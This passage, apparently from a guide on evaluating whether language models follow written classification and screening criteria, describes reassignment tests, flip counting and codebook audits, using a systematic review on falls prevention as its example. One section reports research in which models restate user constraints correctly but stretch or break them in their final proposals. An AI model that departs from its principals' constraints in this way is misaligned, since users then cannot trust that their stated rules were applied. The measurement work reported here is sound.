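Comparing the rewrite with the original shows whether the text has changed, but not whether the model applying the criteria follows it. If the model doesn't follow the rewrite, even a faithful one has no effect, and a faulty one can seem harmless. Suppose the falls team's model uses a general idea of "older people" instead of the clause "aged 65 or over". The clause then changes no decisions, so the team may conclude that it is safe. The problem appears when the team switches to a model that applies the clause as written.

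### Names, definitions and examples

When a model sorts texts into categories, the category's name, its written definition and any labelled examples in the prompt can all influence the answer. They usually suggest the same category, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used.

A model can give a plausible answer from a category's name, because it has met words like "protest" many times in training. But projects define protest differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) points out that one US project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another coding scheme excludes them. Their later paper, *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), adds that one project requires "a large number" of participants and another at least three, and that one includes labour strikes while another excludes them. A model that relies on the name alone will apply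 the same idea of protest to all of these projects.

Definitions can also draw distinctions that the category names don't suggest. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a scheme for coding political events. The scheme codes announcing a hunger strike as a threat, carrying one out as a protest, and ending one after negotiations as yielding.

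### How the reassignment test works

The reassignment test makes the names and definitions disagree on purpose, so that each answer shows which one it matches.

1. List the category names and their definitions.
2. Attach every definition to a different name, without changing the wording of the definitions.
3. Have the model use the rearranged list to label texts that people have already labelled.
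4. Count the answers that match the definition, the old label or neither.
5. Repeat with other rearrangements, because the result can depend on which names and definitions end up together.

Suppose the falls team sorts its studies by type of exercise and rearranges the list like this:

| Name | Definition now attached to it |
|---|---|
| Tai chi | The participants walk for exercise. |
| Walking | The participants practise keeping their balance. |
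| Balance training | The participants learn a slow Chinese martial art. |

If the definition of walking is now attached to the label "tai chi", then for a study of a walking club, the answer "tai chi" follows the definition, "walking" keeps the old label, and "balance training" does neither. In symbols, a text from category j has the old label ℓ_j, and its definition now belongs to ℓ_π(j). The rearrangement π must move every definition to a different label (π(j) ≠ j for every category), so the two answers always differ.

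### The November 2026 audit

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran this test on news reports of US protests (8 categories), reports of political violence in Pakistan (12 categories) and sentences from party manifestos (49 categories). Mistral-7B, a small open model, labelled 1,000 documents from each set under ten rearrangements.

| Texts | Followed the definition | Kept the old label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
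|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Picking names at random would match the definition about 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, so Mistral did little better than chance, and slightly worse than chance on the protest reports.

Many answers matched neither, partly because the task is hard. Even with every definition under its proper name, Mistral's weighted F1 was only 0.55 on the violence reports and 0.42 on the manifestos, so it would have made many mistakes even if it had relied on every definition.

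A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did better on two of the three sets in a smaller run with 200 documents and one rearrangement. It followed the definition for 24.5% of the protest and violence reports but for none of the manifesto sentences. It still kept the old label for 45% to 57% of the texts in each set.

A common remedy for a model that applies a codebook badly is fine-tuning, or further training on labelled examples. In Halterman and Keith's experiments, fine-tuning raised Mistral's F1 on the violence reports from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on each of the three datasets and repeated the reassignment test. Scores with the ordinary codebook improved in all six cases. With the rearranged codebooks, the models kept the old label 5 to 29 percentage points more often than before, while the share of answers that followed the definition changed by between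 −4 and +2 points. The models had mainly learned the old labelling, so a team that fine-tunes a model and later revises a definition may find that the revision has little effect.

### When examples and definitions disagree

In the audit, Mishra and colleagues also tested prompts with labelled examples. For each document, a program found the 8 to 20 most similar training texts and added them to the prompt with their labels. The researchers then changed the labels on these examples, the definitions, or both. The table gives Mistral's weighted F1 when every definition had a new name, averaged over five rearrangements.

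| Definitions | Labels on the examples | Answers counted as correct | US protests | Violence in Pakistan | Party manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.551 |
| Reassigned | Original | Reassigned | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Reassigned | Reassigned | Reassigned | 0.497 | 0.704 | 0.485 |
| Original | Reassigned | Original | 0.451 | 0.119 | 0.263 |

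Mistral almost never followed the new definitions when the examples kept their old labels. Relabelling the examples to match the new definitions brought its scores most of the way back to their original level.

Mistral could have improved by copying the labels of similar texts, without starting to use the definitions. On the violence reports and manifestos, choosing the most common label among the retrieved examples, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement from the examples. In the last row of the table, the definitions are all correct and only the examples are wrong, yet the score on the violence reports falls from 0.774 to 0.119.

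Anyone who changes a definition should therefore check the examples too. If the falls team lowers its age limit from 65 to 60 but leaves an example in the prompt that rejects a study of 62-year-olds, the model may keep rejecting such studies.

### Fuller definitions and higher scores

Adding detail to a codebook can improve results without making a model follow the definitions more closely. He, Brandt and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on political events in 15 categories. Macro-F1 averaged 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. When the definitions were under the wrong category names, the models' weighted F1 was 0.105 with the short codebook and 0.081 with the fuller one.

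Those last two scores probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers had left some of the original names in the instructions and definitions, so the prompts contradicted themselves. Another of their tests avoids this fault by reversing the order of the entries in the fuller codebook while keeping every name and definition the same. This changed 21.2% of the answers on 312 texts, but accuracy only rose from 61.9% to 62.5%.

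Halterman and Keith found other signs that models were relying on category names. Mistral-7B did better with the names alone than with names and one-sentence definitions. It also gave a welfare label to a manifesto sentence that supported more spending on education, although that label's definition includes the sentence "This category excludes education."

### Concepts that a model already has

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how a model's existing idea of a category affects its labelling. They asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes a comment toxic, and compared the explanations with the definitions in six datasets. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). Adding definitions,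 examples or automatically optimised prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the task name, and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Toxicity labels are partly a matter of opinion, so some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers.

The definitions affected the models' answers. When the researchers substituted definitions from other datasets, the two narrowest lowered the share of comments that models flagged by 7 and 12 percentage points, and the two broadest raised it by 9 and 13. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it didn't indicate when a definition was wrong. One borrowed definition led to slightly higher accuracy than the correct one (82.6% compared with 82.0%).

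A small error in a definition can leave the score unchanged. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on whether one sentence follows from another. Its Matthews correlation was 0.83 with both the correct definitions and slightly wrong ones, in which a sentence "follows" if it is possibly, rather than necessarily, true. On hate speech, where categories vary more between projects, the slightly wrong definitions lowered the correlation from 0.44 to 0.36.

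This matters for self-augmentation because a model asked to define a category will write down the concept it already has. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested how much such a definition helps. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, in which some ordinary words had special meanings, and gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a set of 761 multiple-choice questions about them.

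| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9% |
| Written by the model from its own knowledge | 70.8% |
| Written by a model that had seen the source | 94.9% |
| Copied from the source | 96.6% |

The model's own definitions corrected 86 wrong answers and made 79 correct ones wrong. The definitions clearly affected its decisions but contained none of the missing information. On 180 questions where the definitions gave no obvious clue through shared wording, the model's versions lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 54.4%, while the source definitions raised it to 91.1%.

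The invented meanings are a good stand-in for a team's private conventions. If a team uses a word in its usual sense, a self-written definition will look much better, because the model's concept and the team's labels agree. Higher accuracy after a rewrite therefore doesn't show that the model is applying the team's rule. Testing that requires cases where the usual meaning and the team's rule lead to different decisions.

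### Stronger models and milder changes

The audit's main results come from small, older open models. Its test is also harder than any ordinary revision, because it requires a model to use a familiar word with a completely different meaning. Changing an age limit from 65 to 60 doesn't conflict with what a word usually means, and the shifts that Casanova and colleagues measured suggest that even older models respond to such changes.

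Current frontier models are much better at following an explicit redefinition. Wu and Xiao gave three models 1,244 short questions in which the prompt redefined a word. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. These questions are easier than sorting a manifesto into 49 categories, so the results don't show how the two GPT models would do on the full reassignment test. But they suggest that either GPT model would apply "aged 65 or over" as written, which would make a faulty clause more dangerous than it was with a weaker model.

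Written definitions are harder to follow in real documents. When GPT-5.6 Terra answered 1,500 questions about contracts, adding the contracts' own definitions raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. The definitions corrected 163 answers but made 83 correct answers wrong. Models had written the questions and answer keys, and some of the keys were wrong or depended on other parts of the contract, so not all of the remaining errors are failures to follow a definition.

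A milder test for grading rubrics reverses the scoring scale but keeps the criteria the same. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, making 1 mean excellent and 5 mean poor, then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. On a set of summaries, the scores matched 81.9% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 80.8% for Gemma 4 31B. Two runs with the unchanged rubric matched 86.2% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 97.7% for Gemma, so reversing the scale lowered agreement by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and about 17 for Gemma.

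A grader can also fail to change its verdict when the answer changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded pairs of answers, one written to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it. Its verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of pairs.

### Restating a rule and breaking it

Asking a model what its criteria require is an easy check, but a correct answer only shows that the model can read them. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints. Over several turns, a simulated user pressed for changes with requests such as "Make it more novel." When asked separately to restate the constraints, the models did so almost perfectly, even as their proposals departed from those constraints.

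Kruthof calls this "knows but violates" and counts every conversation in which the model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one in its final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it ranged from 42.1%, again for GPT-5.4, to 98.7%.

Most of these failures were mild. Opus rated 91.1% of them as stretching a constraint rather than breaking it. The failures affected an average of only 3% to 15% of a brief's constraints, depending on the model. Human raters were stricter. Of the 486 constraints that both they and the model judge checked, they marked 61 as stretched or broken, while the judge marked 26.

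Screening one abstract at a time involves no such pressure, so these rates don't carry over to the falls review. But in classification, too, models can restate a rule and still fail to apply it. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B could usually name the category when Halterman and Keith quoted its definition word for word, but both did poorly at applying an added exclusion rule.

### Testing a single clause

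That exclusion test is easy to adapt because it changes one rule at a time. Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook saying that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the documents. They tested all four combinations of original or altered codebook and original or altered document. The model should reject the category only when both are altered.

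The falls team could do the same with a realistic rule by temporarily excluding care-home studies. It would take an abstract that clearly qualifies, make a copy set in a care home, and run both with and without the exclusion.

| Abstract | Original criteria | Criteria with "Exclude studies set in care homes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants live at home | Include | Include |
| Participants live in a care home | Include | Exclude |

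A model that ignores the added rule still gets three of the four decisions right, so a pass should require all four. If the model rejects the care-home study under the original criteria, it is applying a rule those criteria don't contain. Twenty abstracts would take 80 model calls but no new expert labels, because the team already knows what each answer should be.

When a model fails, a more detailed answer can help show where it went wrong. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) argues that agreement with human labels can't distinguish a model that applies a definition from one that relies on something correlated with it. It proposes testing each part of a definition separately, with a quotation from the text as evidence, and combining the results by a stated rule. For the falls review, the model would quote the words that show an exercise programme for older people and the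 words that report falls among the results, and include the study only if it found both. A person could then see which condition the model had misjudged. The model might still have decided first and found the quotation afterwards, so changing the clause and checking whether the answer changes remains the stronger test.

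## Comparing decisions under the old and new criteria

To find out how many papers a rewrite would affect, a team has to screen real papers with both the old and new criteria and look at the flips, which are the papers that get a different decision. The team can't learn this by checking the rewrite's wording or confirming that its model follows written rules.

### Running both versions on the same papers

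The check has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the papers that the team has to screen.
2. Screen the sample with the original criteria.
3. Screen it with the original criteria again, changing nothing.
4. Screen it with the rewrite, keeping the model, its settings and the rest of the prompt the same.
5. Count the flips between the two runs of the original, and between the original and the rewrite.

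The repeat run is necessary because models don't always give the same answer twice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often two small models changed their verdicts when they graded the same answers repeatedly. At a temperature of 1, the rates were 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At a temperature of 0, they were 2.8% and 7.9%. At a rate of 7.9%, about 32 of 400 abstracts would flip even with unchanged criteria. Both models are old, but *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns generally against treating a temperature of 0 as a guarantee of identical output.

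Most of this noise probably comes from borderline papers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities a model assigns to its next word hardly vary between runs when they are close to 0 or 1, but vary significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. A paper that gets different decisions in two runs of the original criteria is therefore worth reading, because the criteria may not settle it. If a paper gets the same decision every time under the original criteria but a different one under the rewrite, that is stronger evidence that the rewrite changed something.

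The model also needs to apply both versions of the criteria to the same papers, because some papers are harder to judge than others. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much this helps when comparing two models on 164 programming problems. If each model solves about half of the problems and the analysis treats their results as separate samples, the scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging each model's results over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain may be larger when one model applies two similar sets of criteria.

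Three runs over 400 abstracts would cost about 16 cents at the price Xue and colleagues paid for GPT-6 Luna.

### The falls review: 31 flips

Suppose the falls team runs this check on 400 abstracts. The two runs of the original criteria give different decisions on 8 of them, while the original and the seven-clause rewrite differ on 31.

| | Rewrite includes | Rewrite excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
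| Original includes | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Original excludes | 9 | 311 | 320 |
| Total | 67 | 333 | 400 |

The decision changed for only 8% of the sample, but the rewritten criteria exclude 22 of the 80 papers that the original criteria include, or more than a quarter.

McNemar's test shows whether the flips lean in one direction more than chance would explain. If the rewrite had no effect on the share of papers included, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b flips from include to exclude and c flips from exclude to include, the formula is:

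χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 9)² / (22 + 9) = 169 / 31 ≈ 5.5

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 5.5 or more about 2% of the time, so the rewrite probably makes the screening stricter. The formula doesn't use the 369 papers whose decisions stayed the same.

Other versions of the test can give different answers when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The formula above exceeded the intended 5% rate of false alarms in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities directly, never exceeded 5% but often missed real differences. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It never exceeded 5% in their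 scenarios and detected nearly as many real differences as the formula. For the falls review, the mid-p version gives a probability of 2.0% and the exact version 2.9%. Both are below 5%, so the choice between them doesn't change the conclusion.

### Lopsided changes and large ones

McNemar's test measures whether more decisions changed in one direction than the other, not how many changed in total. If 50 papers had flipped from include to exclude and another 50 from exclude to include, the test statistic would be (50 − 50)² / 100 = 0, even though a quarter of the decisions were different. A rewrite that added a requirement for randomised trials and dropped the date limit could produce this result if the two changes affected equal numbers of papers.

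Comparing the 31 flips under the rewrite with the 8 in the repeat run shows the amount of change more clearly. The same formula works if b is the number of papers that flipped only under the rewrite and c is the number that flipped only in the repeat run. Papers that flipped in both count toward neither, so b − c is 31 − 8 = 23 however many there are. Since b + c is at most 39, the result is at least 23² / 39 ≈ 13.6. Chance would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand runs, so noise doesn't explain the 31 flips.

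A team should report both comparisons and the number of flips in each direction. It should also read the 31 flipped abstracts, which would take one person about 45 minutes.

### Finding the clause responsible

The team can trace the flips by making one change at a time to the original sentence and screening the sample again. With 8 flips of noise in each comparison, though, a clause that affects only three papers would be hard to detect. Running each version five times and taking the majority decision removes much of the noise. Suppose this leaves 23 flips for the whole rewrite, 18 to exclude and 5 to include. Testing each change separately might then give these results:

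| Change to the original sentence | Flips to exclude | Flips to include |
|---|---|---|
| Require a randomised trial | 9 | 0 |
| Require participants to live at home | 8 | 0 |
| Require participants aged 65 or over | 3 | 0 |
| Require a rate of falls or a number of people who fell | 1 | 0 |
| Remove the date limit | 0 | 5 |
| Add the line about tai chi and balance training | 0 | 0 |

The four added requirements exclude a total of 21 papers when tested separately but only 18 when tested together, because three papers describe non-randomised studies in care homes and are counted under two requirements. Deleting only the requirement about living at home would therefore bring back only five of the eight care-home studies. If the team instead adds the requirements cumulatively, this overlap makes the counts depend on the order. The requirement about living at home would seem to exclude eight papers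 if it came before the one about randomised trials, and five if it came after.

### When nothing flips

If no decision changes in a sample of n papers, the true flip rate could still be above zero. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. It comes from finding the flip rate p at which a sample with no flips would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

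(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 papers, the team can conclude that the rewrite probably changes fewer than about 1% of decisions, which could still mean up to 100 papers in a set of 10,000.

The limit is higher for relevant papers. If only 60 of the 300 papers are relevant, the rewrite could still be rejecting up to 3/60, or 5%, of those. The sample must also contain the kinds of study that a new clause would affect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials, where a lack of recorded harm means little unless we know how thoroughly researchers looked for it. A sample with no care-home studies can't show what a clause about care homes does. The team should deliberately add some and count them separately, because they aren't part of the random sample.

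Finding no changed decisions would be surprising if 2% had differed in the repeat run, since about six papers should then have changed by chance. In that case, the team should check that the program used the rewritten criteria.

### Choosing papers for a person to read

Counting flips shows how many decisions changed, but not whether the old or new decision was right in each case. Without labels, a person has to judge that. They can't read every paper, so the ones on which different models disagree are a good place to start.

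One measure of disagreement, which He and colleagues used to choose tutoring remarks for their experts, is normalised vote entropy:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models and p_c is the share of them that chose category c. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they all choose different categories. Suppose six models sort a study by type of exercise. Three choose balance training, two choose tai chi and one chooses walking, so the shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The sum is 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459. Dividing by log₂ 6, which is 2.585, gives D = 0.56.

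With only two possible answers, six models can't reach a disagreement score of 1. A split of five to one gives 0.25, four to two gives 0.36, and three to three gives 0.39. A screening team should therefore rank its papers by score instead of using a cut-off from a task with more categories. To find which definitions cause the most disagreement, the team can average the scores of the items that at least one model put in each category, weighting each item by the number of models that chose that category.

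Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide evidence that such disagreement is greater on texts that people also find hard. They had 13 models and three people label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same instructions. They measured disagreement among the models on a scale from 0, when all agreed, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the seven studies where people agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts that the people labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts they disagreed on. The difference was nearly the same in the other seven studies.

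They recommend that people first label a small random sample to see how often the criteria give a clear answer. Several models should then label more texts, and people should review the ones on which the models disagree. They should leave out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, since its disagreement may only show that it is weak.

Some texts will remain ambiguous however carefully the team words its criteria, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting the share that qualifies as a range. If 60 of 400 papers clearly qualify and 20 more could reasonably be judged either way, the range is 15% to 20%.

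### When all the models agree

Models often make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't show that a decision is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were more common among models from the same company and among more accurate models. Using better models could therefore leave fewer disagreements to investigate, even though some shared errors remain.

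The same problem occurs in screening, where Huotala and colleagues found that models generally agreed with each other's decisions, with an average score of 0.83 out of 1, even though those decisions matched the published reviews poorly. The models agree partly because they reject irrelevant papers, which make up most of the total.

A rewrite can also make models agree by adding a rule. Six models that split over a study of 62-year-olds will all reject it under "aged 65 or over", and the vote entropy will fall to zero. Screening the sample with several models under both versions is still useful, because a sharp drop in disagreement shows where the rewrite has settled a question. The team must then decide whether it agrees with the answer. It should also read a random selection of the papers on which all the models agreed, to look for shared errors.

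### A five-step audit with labelled data

With labelled texts, reviewers can investigate why the model's decision differs from the reference decision. Tai and Li (2026) propose an audit for this purpose in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. It uses a labelled development sample to find problems and a labelled held-out set that nobody consults when drafting or revising the criteria.

1. **Screen the categories.** The researchers calculate precision, recall and F1 for each category in the development sample. They flag a category if its F1 is clearly the lowest, or if it has the largest gap between precision and recall and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.
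2. **Locate the errors.** They count which wrong labels the model gives to texts from a flagged category, and which other texts it wrongly puts there.
3. **Find the cause.** For each pattern of errors, a person reads five to ten texts alongside the codebook and reaches one of four verdicts.
4. **Repair faulty wording.** They revise one entry at a time, and only if the same fault turns up in most of the texts reviewed.
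5. **Test on held-out data.** They run the original and each revised version with the same model and settings. The results don't lead to further changes in the wording.

The verdicts lead to different actions. The examples below show how they might apply to the falls review.

| Verdict | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Model error: the written rule is clear, but the model didn't apply it | The model rejects a 2015 study of balance training for people in their seventies that reports falls | Leave the wording alone and consider a different prompt or model |
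| Faulty reference label: the rule supports the model's answer, or people labelled similar texts differently | The team's label rejects a care-home study that its sentence allows | Record the problem and review the label |
| Repairable wording: the rule is unclear, but the existing definition settles the case | The model includes a paper that mentions falls only as background | Clarify the rule |
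| New substantive rule: nothing in the criteria settles the case | The participants are aged 60 to 64 | Ask the team |

A revision without a new decision by the experts is justified only when the error comes from wording that can be repaired. This is the same distinction as between a clarification and a new rule, but the audit starts from an observed error instead of a proposed line of text.

Tai and Li also give a rough guide to the size of the held-out sample. If a revision corrects errors without causing new ones, about eight corrected items give a good chance of detecting the effect. If the error affects a share p of the items in a category, the team needs about 8/p items from that category. For an error that affects a tenth of eligible papers, that means 80 eligible papers, or 400 papers in total if a fifth are eligible. Finding problems can take fewer labels. When Tai and Li repeated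 their diagnosis on 200 draws of only 20 development texts per category, it identified the same problems in at least 96% of the draws.

### Reports of political violence

Tai and Li applied the audit to the codebook for political violence in Pakistan, with Llama-3.3-70B as the model. "Other" had the lowest F1 in the development sample. The model labelled 30% of the reports that belonged in "Other" as "Assassination".

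The review found two faults. The entry for "Other" mostly described what didn't fit elsewhere, so it gave the model few positive reasons to choose it. The definition of "Assassination" required deliberate targeting, but the clarification extended the label to any body found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. Tai and Li wrote positive conditions for "Other", then revised "Assassination" so that a body counted only if the report indicated that someone had singled out the victim.

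The table shows F1 on 1,045 held-out reports.

| Category | Original | "Other" revised | Both entries revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| All 12 categories (weighted) | 0.722 | 0.724 | 0.727 |

With both revisions, F1 for "Other" rose by 0.106 (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.185). "Riot" also improved, although nobody had edited its entry, because the model labeled fewer riots as "Other". Weighted F1 barely changed, so a team that looked only at that score would have missed these improvements. It could also miss damage, such as the fall in recall for government attacks on civilians from 0.33 to 0.26, a loss of about six of the 78 reports in that category.

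Tai and Li had not changed that category's entry because its labels were inconsistent. They list six reports of security forces attacking or destroying militants' hideouts or houses. People had labelled three as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on armed groups, while the model labelled all six as attacks on armed groups. Rewording the entry could not fix this, because any rule that treated the six reports alike would contradict three of the labels.

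The original clarification for "Assassination" explicitly accepted any body with bullet wounds, and the revision excludes some of those reports. Tai and Li count the revision as a repair because the definition already required deliberate targeting, but it is harder to classify than the audit suggests. A team in this position should treat the change as a new rule and have someone approve it.

### Credit for summit decisions

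The other codebook sorts politicians' statements about European Council summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame, or describing what happened. Llama chose "descriptive" too often. Of the 70 development statements it gave that label, 29 belonged in other categories.

Tai and Li traced this to conflicting instructions. One line of the codebook classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, but another part allowed politicians to take or give credit for future actions. They added two sentences explaining that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular. On 321 held-out statements, F1 for shared credit rose from 0.589 to 0.653. F1 for descriptive statements fell slightly, from 0.623 to 0.605, because the model now used that label less often.

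Tai and Li then repeated the diagnosis with a second model, Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's main error was treating credit shared between a politician's own government and the EU as credit for that government alone. They wrote another revision, which states that such joint credit counts as sharing, and tested it with both models. The table gives macro F1 on the held-out statements.

| Codebook | Llama | Gemma |
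|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| With the revision based on Llama's errors | 0.679 | 0.654 |
| With the revision based on Gemma's errors added | 0.644 | 0.672 |

Each revision helped the model whose errors had prompted it. The revision based on Llama's errors made practically no difference to Gemma, and the one based on Gemma's errors left Llama slightly below its original score. Unlike Gemma, Llama hadn't tended to misread joint credit, and it applied the new sentences too broadly. This drop didn't appear in the development sample, where the same revision raised Llama's score from 0.733 to 0.756.

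The revisions for political violence transferred better. With both revisions in place, Gemma's held-out F1 rose by 0.052 for "Other" and by 0.080 for "Riot". This may be because the two codebooks had different faults. The violence codebook contained faulty sentences that could be found and corrected. The summit codebook never explained how to recognise joint credit, so each model filled the gap in its own way. By the audit's definitions, a rule about joint credit looks more like a new substantive rule than a repair.

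### What a higher score proves

A higher F1 on held-out data shows that the model now reproduces the reference labels better. That may only mean that the rewrite copies a habit in the labels, such as the falls team's unwritten preference for randomised trials. The reassignment test also showed that a model can reach the right label without using the definition.

The summit codebook shows how much labels can depend on things nobody wrote down. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tai and Li cite a later study in which independent coders with only the published codebook reached about 0.43. A model working from the same text faces the same difficulty. A revision that raises the model's score may capture a convention the original coders used, or it may simply fit their labels.

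Tai and Li suggest a stronger test, in which independent people apply both versions of the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues did something similar when they clarified the instructions for one of their 14 studies. Agreement among three human labellers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The three labellers had written the new instructions and had already labelled the same texts, so newcomers might have agreed less. Even perfect agreement would show only that the rule is clear, and the team would still have to decide whether it is the rule they want.

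### Accepting, revising or discarding a rewrite

The original should stay in place unless the rewrite fixes a known problem and the team can account for the decisions that changed.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The rewrite fixes the problem, the flips beyond the noise come from changes that someone has checked or approved, and no important category does worse on held-out data | Accept it |
| Some flips come from a missing condition or an unapproved clause | Revise it: restore the condition, and remove the clause or ask the team about it, then run the comparison again |
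| The problem remains, held-out results get worse, or nobody can explain the flips | Discard it |
| There are no more flips than in the repeat run, and no known problem to fix | Keep the original |

If there are no labels, a person's reading of the flipped papers has to take the place of the held-out results.

The seven-clause rewrite of the falls sentence needs revision. The team would restore the date limit and remove the requirements about age, setting, study design and the way of counting falls, except any it wants to adopt. If it adopts none, the rewrite will be the original sentence, slightly reworded, plus a line about tai chi and balance training that changed no decisions. The team could drop that line too, unless it plans to use a weaker model that might need it.

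The team should make a new comparison whenever it changes the model that applies the criteria, because a revision that helps one model can harm another. It should do the same after changing the criteria, the examples in the prompt or the source of the papers. Companies sometimes update a model without announcing it, so the team should also repeat the test before each large batch. The easiest way is to save the 400 abstracts with their decisions, the model version and the date, then screen them again with the current criteria. If many more than 8 decisions have changed, the cause is probably something other than the wording.

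Once a team has changed the wording of its criteria in response to held-out labels, those labels have become development data, and the team needs a fresh set to test the next revision.
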